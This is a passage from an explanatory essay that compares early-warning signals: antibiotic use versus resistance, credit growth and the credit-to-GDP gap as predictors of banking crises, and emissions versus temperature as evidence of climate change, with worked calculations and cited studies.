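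One hospital also can't use another's thresholds. At Khawlah Hospital, also in Oman, the important drugs differed from those at the Royal Hospital, and their thresholds were below median use, so an alarm would have sounded more than half the time. The Royal Hospital's model also included a threshold for alcohol hand rub, which suggests that how many antibiotic doses a hospital can safely use depends partly on how well it stops bacteria from spreading.

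The THRESHOLDS study group compares a threshold for antibiotic use to a sustainable yield in forestry, the amount foresters can cut each year without shrinking the forest. Such thresholds are attractive because they would let doctors use antibiotics freely up to a limit, but so far they come from fitting past data. López-Lozano and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to restrict use in a trial and see whether resistance responds as predicted.

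### Does resistance fall when people use fewer antibiotics?

Antibiotic consumption usually does warn of resistant infections in individual patients. Poku and colleagues cite a review of 24 studies in which resistance appeared within a month of treatment and faded over the following 3 to 12 months. Another review covered almost 18,000 patients, most of them children, and found that resistance generally lasted 1 to 3 months. However, one study found that people who had taken fluoroquinolones one to two years earlier were still more likely to carry certain resistant gut bacteria.

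The evidence for whole populations is more mixed. The THRESHOLDS study group cites a review as evidence that hospital programmes against unnecessary prescribing can reduce both antibiotic use and resistance without harming patients. Europa Press reports that MRSA bloodstream infections across Europe were 19% less common in 2025 than in 2019, although they have increased in the last two years. Lower antibiotic use in 2020 and 2021 may have contributed to the decline, but ECDC put use in 2024 slightly above its 2019 level. Better infection control is at least as plausible an explanation, and European totals are not enough to distinguish between the two.

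Redacción Médica's *España reduce el consumo de antibióticos más que Europa* (2026) reports that Spain has reduced its antibiotic consumption by more than Europe as a whole, yet bloodstream infections with resistant *E. coli* have risen by 76% since 2019. There are several possible reasons. Spain still uses 21% more antibiotics than the EU average, so its consumption may still be too high. It also leads the EU in hospital use of last-resort antibiotics, which is hard to see in a total of all doses. And once a resistant strain is common, it can spread from person to person without much help from new prescriptions. Infections might have risen even faster without the cut, but a national total can't show that.

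One kind of resistance can rise while another falls, even in a country where antibiotic use is low. Sweden's public health agency, Folkhälsomyndigheten, reports that the country sold 10.67 defined daily doses of antibiotics per 1,000 inhabitants per day in 2025, about half the EU level in 2024. Resistance in Swedish farm animals has generally been low and stable. One important type of resistant *E. coli* has become rarer in chickens, but resistance to three older kinds of antibiotic has increased in *E. coli* from chickens and pigs.

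A fall in antibiotic consumption is therefore a poor reason to withdraw a warning about resistant infections. In the EU as a whole, consumption fell by 5% between 2019 and 2025, while bloodstream infections with *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins rose by 16.4%. Infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems, which doctors reserve for severe cases, rose by 72%. About 90% of antibiotic use takes place outside hospitals, but carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* spreads largely inside them, so total consumption was unlikely to track these infections closely.

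### Doses, samples and deaths as signals

The alternatives to counting doses are measuring the share of patients' bacteria that resist treatment and counting deaths from resistant infections. The most recent large-scale figures as of November 2026 follow.

| Signal | Latest figure | Age of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Doses sold | EU: 5% below 2019 level in 2025 | 11 months |
| Resistant share of tested samples | World: one in six in 2023 | Almost 3 years |
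| Deaths | World: over 1 million in 2021 | Almost 5 years |

Deaths are the slowest of the three indicators. When WHO warned in November 2026 that resistance threatens modern medicine, the death toll it gave was still the one for 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). The warning also included a projection of 39 million deaths by 2050. ECDC's figure of more than 35,000 deaths a year in the EU and its neighbours is an estimate for 2020. The delay is partly due to the difficulty of attributing deaths to resistance. Many people who die of resistant infections were already seriously ill, so researchers have to estimate how many would have lived if the drug had worked. These estimates can be badly wrong. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients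 in 19 Asian countries in which resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested. A death toll comes too late to serve as a warning, but it helps show how much a successful response would be worth.

The number of doses sold is the only one of the three measures that governments and doctors control directly, which makes it a sensible target. EU countries have agreed to cut consumption by 20% between 2019 and 2030, and *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues, 2026) reports some progress on the consumption targets. But the *Klebsiella* figures suggest that a country could meet its target for doses and still miss its targets for infections.

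The resistant share of samples is the best warning of the three for most purposes. It is a state indicator, or close to one, and it rises whether the resistant bacteria arrived through heavy prescribing, bad plumbing or a transferred patient. Doctors and hospitals can also act on it directly. If half of a hospital's *E. coli* samples resist the usual drug, doctors can switch to another immediately, and the hospital can isolate carriers without first finding out why resistance rose. But the warning is early only for people who might catch the same strain next, since most of those whose samples test positive are already ill.

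The share of infections that are resistant depends on who gets tested. *WHO warns AMR still threatens medicine* (2026), on the news site AiSeek, reports a share of one in six among laboratory-confirmed infections. Where tests are scarce, doctors may send samples mainly from patients whose first treatment has failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is. The share can also rise because susceptible infections have become rarer, even if the number of resistant ones has not changed. Europe avoids this problem by basing its targets on the number of resistant bloodstream infections relative to population.

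The larger problem is that much of the world cannot produce the figure reliably. The Straits Times reports that only 36% of countries have a laboratory able to test all the bacteria and fungi that WHO monitors. Sales figures are often easier to get because drug companies and wholesalers already keep them. In a country without laboratories, doses sold may be the only one of the three signals available, even though it is a weak warning.

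## Does credit growth warn of defaults and banking crises?

Fast growth in lending has preceded many banking crises by two to five years, a much longer warning than hospitals get from a rise in antibiotic use. But about half or more of these warnings have been false, and some countries have had a banking crisis without a lending boom of their own.

### Why bad loans look rarest near the peak

New loans rarely default immediately, because the borrower has just passed the lender's checks. Trouble usually comes later, when the borrower loses a job or their business fails. A boom also hides weak borrowers, because while house prices are rising, people who can't keep up their payments can sell for more than they owe or borrow again against the higher value.

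Drehmann and Juselius follow the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger in describing this as a loop. Lending raises incomes and asset prices, which makes lenders more willing to take risks and lend more. When prices stop rising, struggling borrowers can no longer repay their loans by selling assets or refinancing. Defaults then use up the banks' capital, banks lend less, and prices fall further.

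Suppose banks lend 100 a year, each loan stays on their books for five years, and 4% of loans go bad, always in the third year after the bank grants them. Now suppose lending doubles during a three-year boom, and 8% of the loans made during the boom go bad because banks are less careful.

| Year | New loans | Total loans | Loans going bad | Bad-loan ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
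| 1 | 200 | 600 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 200 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 50 | 750 | 16 | 2.1% |

The bad-loan ratio, the share of loans that have gone bad, falls throughout the boom because new loans raise the total at once but add to the bad loans only after a delay. The ratio is lowest in year 3, when the banks hold 600 of unusually risky loans, and quadruples a year later. New lending, by contrast, doubles in year 1.

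Real bank losses behave in much the same way. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), written by an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, compares possible warning signs and finds that losses are a poor one in good times. Losses are low in both a mild upswing and an extreme boom, so low losses don't distinguish the two.

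### The credit-to-GDP gap

A growing economy can support more debt, so economists usually divide private debt by GDP. The ratio also drifts upwards over decades as more people and firms gain access to loans. The credit-to-GDP gap is meant to remove that drift:

gap = ratio of credit to GDP − its long-term trend

The gap is a state indicator because it is based on total debt, but it opens mainly when new lending has been fast for several years.

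The trend comes from a standard tool called the Hodrick–Prescott filter. It picks the trend values *T* that minimise

Σ (ratio_*t* − *T*_*t*)² + λ Σ [(*T*_*t*+1 − *T*_*t*) − (*T*_*t* − *T*_*t*−1)]²

The first sum penalises distance between the trend and the data, the second penalises bends in the trend, and λ sets the balance between them. Studies of the business cycle use a λ of 1,600 for quarterly data. The Basel guide uses 400,000, which produces a very slow-moving, almost straight trend. *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?* (Drehmann and Yetman, 2021) justifies this value on the grounds that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles (1,600 × 4⁴ is roughly 400,000). The trend is also one-sided, meaning that its value for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter, because officials at the time would not have had later data.

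In the first quarter of 2006, British households and non-financial firms owed £1,708 billion, or 134.3% of GDP, which was £1,271 billion. The ratio's trend was 128.1%, so the gap was 6.2 percentage points.

The Basel guide turns the gap into extra capital that banks should hold, called the countercyclical capital buffer. Below a gap of 2 points the buffer is zero, and above 10 points it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more). In between,

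buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6.2 gives a buffer of 1.3%, so a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £1.3 billion of capital. The Basel Committee intends the buffer mainly to absorb losses, so that banks can keep lending in a crisis. The buffer may also restrain the boom by making credit more expensive, which the Committee regards as a side benefit.

Britain's gap passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before its crisis began, but did not reach 10 points until the third quarter of 2006. Banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, so even if the data had arrived instantly, they might not have had to hold the full buffer until the quarter the crisis began.

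This example also overstates how well the guide works, because its good performance in those years is partly a result of its design. The Basel Committee chose the upper threshold so that the buffer would have reached its maximum before major crises, including the American one that had just happened.

### Debt totals and debt payments

Drehmann and Juselius compared the gap with a newer measure, the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and required repayments. Suppose private debt equals 150% of income, the interest rate is 4%, and borrowers repay 5% of the debt each year. Debt service then takes 13.5% of income. If the interest rate rises to 6%, debt service takes 16.5% of income, even though nobody has taken out a new loan.

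Their 2012 draft covers 25 crises in 27 economies, with data from 1980 for most countries. When they counted any signal in the five years before a crisis as correct, the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.93 for the credit gap and 0.91 for the debt service ratio. The scores for individual quarters were lower. The credit gap stayed near 0.80 throughout the five years and peaked at 0.84 in the second year before a crisis. The debt service ratio scored almost 0.90 in the last quarter before a crisis but could not be distinguished from chance five years before.

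This order makes sense because people borrow first and the payments fall due later. It also means that the debt service ratio is more useful to a supervisor who can act within months, while a regulator who must give banks a year's notice needs the credit gap.

In 2018, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, extended the tests to household debt and to borrowing from abroad. Their AUROC scores for some of the indicators were:

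| Quarters before the crisis | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Debt service ratio, all private borrowers | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Debt service ratio, households | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Property prices relative to trend | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

Property prices predict crises fairly well two years ahead but do worse than chance in the last quarter before a crisis, because by then they have usually started to fall. Officials can easily mistake that fall for a healthy correction. The differences in score between the credit gap and the debt service ratio are not statistically significant, and 12 of the 19 crises behind these scores were part of the global crisis of 2007–09.

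Aldasoro and colleagues also chose an alarm threshold for each indicator. They picked the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate, among thresholds that caught at least two thirds of crises. For the credit gap, the best threshold was 9 points, which caught 80% of 30 crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of 26%. For household debt service, it was 1.4 points above the 20-year average, which caught 68% of 19 crises with a ratio of 19%. Also requiring a recent property boom allowed the credit gap's threshold to fall to 4 points and reduced its noise-to-signal ratio to 21%.

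By Aldasoro and colleagues' own rule of thumb, a crisis followed only about half of the alarms. They describe a ratio of about 20% as one false call for every five correct ones, which is far too favourable because the ratio compares rates, not counts.

Their readings for June 2017 provide a small test on new data. The credit gap and the debt service ratio were both above their thresholds in Canada, China and Hong Kong. None of the three had a systemic banking crisis within three years, so all three warnings were false by the usual standard. However, large Chinese property developers began to default in 2021, and three cases are too few to judge an indicator.

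### Credit growth together with rising asset prices

Credit growth by itself is a weak warning. In Greenwood and colleagues' data for 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, a one-standard-deviation increase in the three-year growth of private debt relative to GDP raised the chance of a crisis within three years by only 5.3 percentage points.

Combining credit growth with asset prices gave much better predictions. A country is in the business "red zone" when three-year growth in business debt relative to GDP is in the top fifth of the sample and share price growth is in the top third. The household version uses household debt and house prices. In either red zone, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 40%, compared with 7% in normal times.

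Both conditions matter. A crisis followed 45% of the time when business debt and share prices both grew fast, but about 19% of the time when only debt did. Greenwood and colleagues argue that fast borrowing and rising prices together suggest that lenders have become unusually eager to lend, while fast borrowing alone might only mean that firms have found good investments.

The table below gives their results for several versions of the alarm. The looser version in the last row only requires debt growth to be in the top two fifths and price growth to be in the top two thirds.

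| Alarm | Alarm years followed by a crisis within three years | Crises signalled | False alarm rate | Average notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 34 of 75 (45%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 11% | 2.9 years |
| Household red zone | 42 of 114 (37%) | 21 of 44 (48%) | 16% | 3.7 years |
| Either | 61 of 170 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Both at once | 15 of 19 (79%) | 7 of 44 (16%) | 3% | 3.0 years |
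| Either, looser version | 103 of 515 (20%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 59% | 6.3 years |

A warning issued only when both sectors overheat is seldom wrong but misses five crises in six. The looser version catches four in five and gives more than six years' notice, but it would also have been on during most calm years. No row combines early notice with few misses and few false alarms.

Of the 18 crises that the red zone missed, nine were narrow misses that the looser thresholds caught. Growth was very low or negative after most of those nine. Seven of the other nine came soon after an earlier crisis, before lending had time to boom again. Predicting another crisis when banks are still weakened by the last one probably requires a different warning sign.

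The warning comes early enough to act on. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, before its crisis began in 2007. Greenwood and colleagues got similar results when they set the thresholds for fast growth from past data only, so the findings don't depend on hindsight about what counts as fast. The results were also similar when they left out 2008 and everything after it.

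Their evidence on the cost of false alarms is weaker. Growth over the three years after a false alarm was close to normal, which they take as a hint that such alarms may not cost much. But this only shows how economies fared after a boom that did not end in a crisis, not how much growth they would have lost if officials had cut the boom short.

### Disputes about the trend

The credit gap is measured against a trend that is hard to estimate in real time. The filter gives different results at the end of a series than in the middle, and officials always need the estimate at the end. A long boom also raises the trend. Britain's trend rose by about 0.3 points a quarter in 1999 and by more than 2 points a quarter in early 2009. After the bust, debt falls while the trend stays high. Spain's gap was −50.7 points in June 2017, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, so Spanish lending could have grown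 fast for some time before the gap turned positive.

The econometrician James Hamilton argues that nobody should use the filter, partly because it can produce cycles that are not in the data. Drehmann and Yetman accept his criticisms but reply that the gap is only an indicator and should be judged by how well it predicts. They tested it in 41 economies against Hamilton's alternative, which forecasts credit from its level several years earlier and measures how far actual credit exceeds the forecast. His method did slightly better than the gap when all countries shared one forecasting equation, but it did poorly when each country had its own, because the equation starts to forecast fast growth during a long boom.

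The practical difference was tiny. About 30% of signals were wrong whichever gap was used, or roughly three years in ten, and the better method corrected only about three months of that. *Measuring the Credit Gap*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, concludes that simple five-year growth in the ratio predicts crises more reliably than the filtered gap. If the methods are this close, simple growth is a good candidate for the default, since anyone can calculate and check it. *Augmented credit-to-GDP gap as a more reliable indicator for macroprudential policy decision-making*, a Croatian National Bank study, tries instead to repair the filter, using forecasts to reduce the bias at the end of the series.

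The value of λ is also in dispute. Kauko and Tölö (2020), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap as a banking crisis*, point out that the researchers who chose 400,000 had less than three decades of data, and that half of the post-war crises in their own sample happened in 2007–08 and were effectively one event. Using almost 150 years of data from 17 countries, with Germany and Japan largely left out, they found that the best value was about 26,000. This implies that credit cycles are about twice as long as business cycles, whereas 400,000 implies that they are four times as long.

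Over the whole period, however, the AUROC improved only from 0.61 to 0.63, which could be due to chance. A second statistical test favoured the lower value more clearly. It is more worrying that both scores are so low. The gap did much better for crises after 1980 than over the full period, so its good reputation is based on a few recent decades. Kauko and Tölö reasonably advise regulators to compare several trends before acting on one.

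### Poorer countries and imported crises

In a country where many people are getting their first bank loan, debt can outgrow GDP for years without being excessive. Such countries also have shorter records, which makes any trend less certain. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* lists the gap's performance in emerging markets among the main criticisms of it. The paper's defence is that the gap has still been a robust single indicator across a large group of countries and crises.

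The individual cases are mixed. In the Basel Committee's figures, the gap averaged 18 points in the year before Mexico's crisis of 1994 and 11 before South Korea's in 1997, but only 1.5 before South Africa's in 1989, which was too low to warrant any buffer. Drehmann and Yetman found that Hamilton's method improved on the filter by more in emerging markets than elsewhere, which suggests that the choice of trend matters more there. These countries also have too little data on household debt to test the household measures thoroughly.

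A banking crisis can also start abroad. Germany's credit gap averaged −11 points in the year before its 2007 crisis, and Japan's was −6 before 2008. Their banks lost money on foreign loans and securities, which a measure of domestic debt does not cover. Drehmann and Juselius left out crises caused only by foreign losses, and Aldasoro and colleagues left out imported ones. Those exclusions are fair when testing whether domestic booms end badly, but they overstate how much protection a regulator would have had, because German taxpayers had to deal with the crisis wherever it began.

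Regulators have two partial answers. Under the Basel rules, each bank's buffer is an average of the buffers in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each. If the United States requires a 2.5% buffer and Germany requires none, a German bank with 30% of its loans in the United States and the rest in Germany must hold 0.75%. Regulators can also watch other countries' booms. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in Greenwood and colleagues' sample were in it. With that taken into account, Germany's chance of a crisis within three years was 37% in their model.

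Some bank failures don't involve bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Neither the credit gap nor the bad-loan ratio measures that kind of risk.

### How regulators use the gap now

The current international guidance, the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), keeps the credit gap as a common starting point. National authorities must calculate and publish the gap, but it need not dominate their decisions. They should check it against other evidence, such as asset prices and borrowers' ability to pay. The guidance warns that the gap can widen merely because GDP has fallen. It refers readers to the 2010 document for the method, so the disputed λ is still in place after more than a decade of criticism.

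Most of this was already in the 2010 version. The older text justified the gap partly by its proven usefulness in many countries, while the new one mentions only its close link to the buffer's purpose, though that may just be editing. The new guidance also covers buffers for a single sector, such as home loans, which regulators can raise in response to a boom that barely shows in total credit.

A bigger change is the "positive neutral" buffer, which authorities may now require even when there is no sign of excessive credit. Banks build it up in ordinary times, and regulators can release it after any sudden shock, including one unrelated to lending. Because the buffer does not depend on an early warning, it also covers crises that the credit gap fails to predict. However, banks must fund the extra capital in every calm year.

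### Did expected-loss accounting give earlier warning?

Until 2018, international accounting rules allowed banks to record a loss on a loan only after something had gone wrong, such as a missed payment. After the 2008 crisis, critics said this made banks recognise losses too late. The replacement standard, IFRS 9, requires banks to record losses they expect. The largest American banks moved to a similar rule in 2020.

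The basic calculation is

expected loss = chance of default × share lost in a default × amount owed

Under IFRS 9, a bank counts the chance of default over the next 12 months for a healthy loan, and over the loan's whole remaining life once its risk has risen significantly. Take a £200,000 loan on which the bank would lose 30% in a default. If the chance of default in the next year is 1%, the bank records an expected loss of £600. If the borrower's industry then gets into trouble and the chance of default over the life of the loan reaches 20%, the figure jumps to £12,000. Under the old rule, the bank might have recorded nothing until the borrower stopped paying. (The American rule counts the whole life of every loan from the start.)

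The new rules therefore bring losses into the accounts before defaults occur, but only once the bank expects them. Near the peak of a boom, unemployment is low, house prices are high and recent defaults are few, so an honest estimate of losses is likely to be low. In the invented boom above, a bank that relied on its past default rate of 4% would have expected 24 of its 600 boom-time loans to go bad, but 48 did. If over-optimism drives lending booms, as Greenwood and colleagues believe, expected losses will tend to be too low when the danger is greatest.

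The new rules had their first large test in 2020. They worked in the sense that many banks sharply increased their provisions, the money they set aside for bad loans, in the first half of the year, before most of the feared defaults could have happened. But the provisions rose after the pandemic had struck, so they gave no warning of the recession, and banks released much of the money in 2021 because government support had kept defaults low. The recession did not follow a lending boom, so it did not test whether banks would recognise one in time. On this evidence, the new rules brought the outcome indicator forward by months, while the credit gap can give years of warning.

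Figures on losses are more useful than the credit gap for deciding when to release the buffer. Britain's credit gap kept widening after its crisis began and reached 23.8 points in early 2009, because GDP was falling while debt was still growing. A regulator who followed the gap mechanically would have required the full buffer when banks most needed to draw on it. The Basel Committee instead suggests reducing the buffer as banks report their losses, or sooner if markets show severe stress.

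## Did emissions or temperature give the earlier warning of climate change?

Emissions gave the earlier warning, by several decades. Scientists could estimate in 1896 how extra carbon dioxide would affect the climate, while temperature records did not clearly show a human influence until the 1990s. But the early estimates were badly wrong about how fast the danger would grow, and records of fuel burned could not show whether the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. Showing that required precise measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, which began in the late 1950s.

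The table shows roughly what a careful scientist could have concluded from each series at the time.

| Year | Fuel burned | Carbon dioxide in the air | Global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Adds about 0.1% a year to the air's carbon dioxide, if nothing removes it | No reliable series | No sign of a human effect |
| 1938 | 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 50 years | Probably rising, on weak evidence | Rising, cause uncertain |
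| 1960 | Growing fast | Rising | No clear trend |
| 1979 | Growing fast | Rising by about half of what people emit | No clear human effect |
| 1988 | Still growing | Still rising | Rising, cause disputed |
| 1995 | Still growing | Still rising | Human influence likely |

### The first estimates

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the ground by about 5 to 6 °C, depending on latitude. He was trying to explain the ice ages, and he discussed coal only by quoting a colleague, Arvid Högbom, at length. Högbom estimated that burning coal worldwide added about a thousandth of the amount of carbon dioxide already in the air each year, and that the weathering of rocks removed about as much. Even without that removal, burning coal at that rate would have taken about a thousand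 years to double the concentration.

Arrhenius had both an input indicator and a causal theory, but together they gave him no reason for alarm. His estimate of the warming was too high by modern standards, but his more important error was underestimating the growth of fossil emissions, which are now more than twenty times what they were when he wrote.

Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, studied fuel use, carbon dioxide and temperature together, according to Physics World. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that three quarters of the carbon dioxide released by burning fuel over the previous 50 years had stayed in the air and was warming the world by 0.003 °C a year. Weather stations measured a rise of 0.005 °C a year.

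Callendar took the observed rise in temperature as confirmation. In *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary on his paper, Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) say that he was wrong, because the human influence was probably too small to exceed natural variability until the 1970s. *On increasing global temperatures* (2013) shows that Callendar's figures agree very well with modern ones, so bad thermometers did not cause the error.

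Global temperature then hardly changed between about 1940 and the mid-1970s, even though fossil emissions more than tripled. As an early warning, temperature had given a premature alarm in 1938 and then three decades of false reassurance.

### Why measuring the air mattered

It was hard to predict whether the ocean would absorb the extra carbon dioxide, and experts wrongly expected that it would. Archer and Pierrehumbert note that Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, writing two decades after Callendar, concluded that the ocean would take up carbon dioxide in about ten years. If they had been right, a record of fuel burned would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

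Callendar's evidence that carbon dioxide was rising was inconclusive. According to the American Meteorological Society's *The Callendar Effect*, his baseline came from one set of measurements made between 1898 and 1900 at Kew, near London, close to a source of the gas.

Charles Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, measured carbon dioxide in air far from any chimney. Oxford Research Encyclopedias' *CO2 in the Atmosphere* dates the start of his monitoring to 1957 at the South Pole and 1958 at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. At Mauna Loa the concentration falls by several parts per million each summer, when northern plants are growing, and rises again in winter. That swing is much larger than the yearly rise, but it is regular enough that averaging over a year removes it.

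The rise in atmospheric CO2 was clear almost at once. *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (Keeling, 1960) reported a small but persistent increase in Antarctica, and Keeling (1978) later described the difference between 1958 and 1959 as the first unmistakable evidence of a rise. The Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve* shows that the average rose again in 1960. Keeling (1976) found a total rise of 3.4% between 1959 and 1971, with a slowdown in the mid-1960s. But the annual average at Mauna Loa has never fallen.

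Researchers could then compare the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air with the fuel record to estimate how much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed there. A 1965 report to US President Lyndon Johnson showed that only about half did, as Rahmstorf (2015) recounts. This also ruled out a natural source for the rise. If oceans and soils had released more carbon dioxide than they absorbed, the air would have gained more than people emitted.

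Anyone can repeat the check with recent figures. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put emissions for 2020–25 at about 250 billion tonnes and the rise in concentration since 2019 at 15.6 parts per million. One part per million is about 7.8 billion tonnes, so the air gained

15.6 × 7.8 ≈ 122 billion tonnes

which is 49% of what people emitted.

The concentration is also better measured than emissions. Forster and colleagues give 425.6 parts per million for 2025 with an uncertainty of 0.4, or about 0.1%, compared with 8% for fossil emissions and 70% for emissions from land use. Researchers and governments also disagree about what counts as an emission. For 2023, governments' reports of all greenhouse gases add up to 10.6 billion tonnes less than the researchers' total of 56.3 billion, mainly because governments count the extra growth of managed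 forests as a removal. Measuring the concentration doesn't require that choice. The concentration is easy to project, too. In November 2025, Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) projected a figure for the year that was only 0.1 parts per million too high.

### From tonnes to degrees

Johnson's advisers could not say how much warming the extra carbon dioxide would cause. The US National Academy of Sciences' 1979 Charney report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3 °C of warming, a figure that Rahmstorf considers well confirmed. The report also warned that the ocean would slow the observed warming, so waiting to see it before acting might mean acting too late.

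Arrhenius had already noticed that equal percentage increases in carbon dioxide produce roughly equal amounts of warming. In modern notation,

eventual warming = *S* × log₂(concentration / pre-industrial concentration)

where *S* is the climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling.

By this formula, each extra part per million of carbon dioxide traps slightly less additional heat than the one before. But as emissions accumulate, oceans and plants also absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, which leaves more in the air. These two effects roughly cancel, so warming from carbon dioxide rises almost in a straight line with the total that people have emitted.

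This near-proportional relation makes the arithmetic very simple. Forster and colleagues use a central estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the warming is

40 × 10 × 0.45 / 1,000 = 0.18 °C a decade

The figure of 40 billion tonnes a year is now slightly low. Forster and colleagues put emissions in 2025 at about 42 billion tonnes, and the Global Carbon Project's projection for 2026 is 43.3 billion. Either figure gives about 0.19 °C of warming a decade. The estimate of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes is much less certain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives a likely range of about 0.27 to 0.63 °C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, that range implies about 0.11 to 0.25 °C a decade.

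Total human-caused warming is faster, at 0.27 °C a decade over 2016–25. Carbon dioxide contributes the most. Methane, other greenhouse gases and the decline of air pollution that used to reflect sunlight also add to it.

### Why detecting the warming took decades

Temperature varies a lot from year to year, mostly because heat moves between the ocean and the air. Forster and colleagues find that 2024 was 0.15 °C warmer than human influence alone would have made it, while 2022 was 0.06 °C cooler. These two departures differ by 0.21 °C, which is more than carbon dioxide adds in a decade. 2025 was 0.12 °C cooler than 2024, although people emitted enough carbon dioxide that year to add about 0.02 °C.

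How long does a trend take to emerge from such noise? Suppose temperatures vary randomly around a straight line by a typical amount σ. After *n* years, the standard error of the line's slope is about

3.5 × σ / *n*^1.5 per year

By the usual convention, a trend counts as real if it is at least twice its standard error. With σ at 0.1 °C, a trend needs this many years:

| Warming per decade from carbon dioxide | If each year varies independently | If half of each year's departure carries over to the next |
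|---|---|---|
| 0.03 °C (Callendar's estimate) | 38 | 54 |
| 0.11 °C (at average emissions in the 1970s) | 16 | 23 |
| 0.18 °C (roughly now) | 11 | 16 |

The last column is more realistic because warm and cool years tend to cluster. Even so, these figures overstate how useful temperature is as an indicator. A trend of exactly the required length passes the test only about half the time, and some natural swings in temperature last for decades. Passing the test also doesn't identify the cause of the warming.

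James Hansen, who led NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told the US Senate in June 1988 that he was 99% confident the warming was a real trend and not chance. The world was then about 0.4 °C warmer than its 1951–80 average, which was three times the typical variation between years. He also attributed the trend to greenhouse gases with high confidence, which many other climate scientists thought premature. His modelling paper that year more cautiously predicted that greenhouse warming would be clearly identifiable in the 1990s.

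The paper's timing was good. In 1990 the IPCC still thought unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more, but in 1995 it concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Researchers had begun to compare patterns of warming as well as averages. For example, greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both.

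That was 35 years after Keeling reported the rise in carbon dioxide and 16 years after the Charney report. By Forster and colleagues' figures, people emitted about 440 billion tonnes between 1980 and 1995, enough for another 0.2 °C of warming, and about 1,130 billion tonnes in the 30 years after 1995, enough for a further 0.5 °C. The late temperature signal therefore explains only part of the delay in acting. The cost and politics of replacing fossil fuels explain much of the rest.

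### What only temperature could supply

Temperature records can show that emissions warm the planet, which no amount of emissions data can do. If the world had not warmed by now, there would be strong reason to doubt the theory.

The observed warming in 2025 (1.39 °C above the average for 1850–1900) closely matches the human-caused warming that Forster and colleagues estimate (1.37 °C). Their methods use observed temperatures to estimate the human share, so the match is not an independent test.

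Forecasts made in advance are a fairer test. The middle scenario in Hansen's 1988 paper overestimated later warming by roughly 50%. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues reviewed old climate models in 2019 and traced most of that error to the scenario's assumptions about gases other than carbon dioxide, chiefly methane and the chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. The model was much more accurate about how temperature responds to a given amount of greenhouse gas.

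Temperature also helps to pin down the sensitivity *S*, though less than one might hope, because burning fuel has often cooled the planet as well as warmed it. Coal and oil contain sulphur, which forms aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Scientists add up such influences as forcings, changes in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. A rough estimate of sensitivity is

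*S* ≈ 3.9 × warming / (total forcing − heat still accumulating)

where 3.9 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Forster and colleagues put the total forcing at 3.1 and the heat still accumulating, nearly all of it in the ocean, at about 1.1. With 1.37 °C of warming, *S* comes out at 2.7 °C.

Their estimate of the aerosol forcing runs from −0.4 to −1.6, with a central value of −0.96. If the weak end is right, total forcing is higher and *S* falls to 2.1 °C. If the strong end is right, greenhouse gases must have warmed the world a great deal to overcome so much cooling, and *S* rises to 3.9 °C. The same thermometer readings fit both values, so researchers have to narrow the range with other evidence, such as how far temperature fell in past ice ages.

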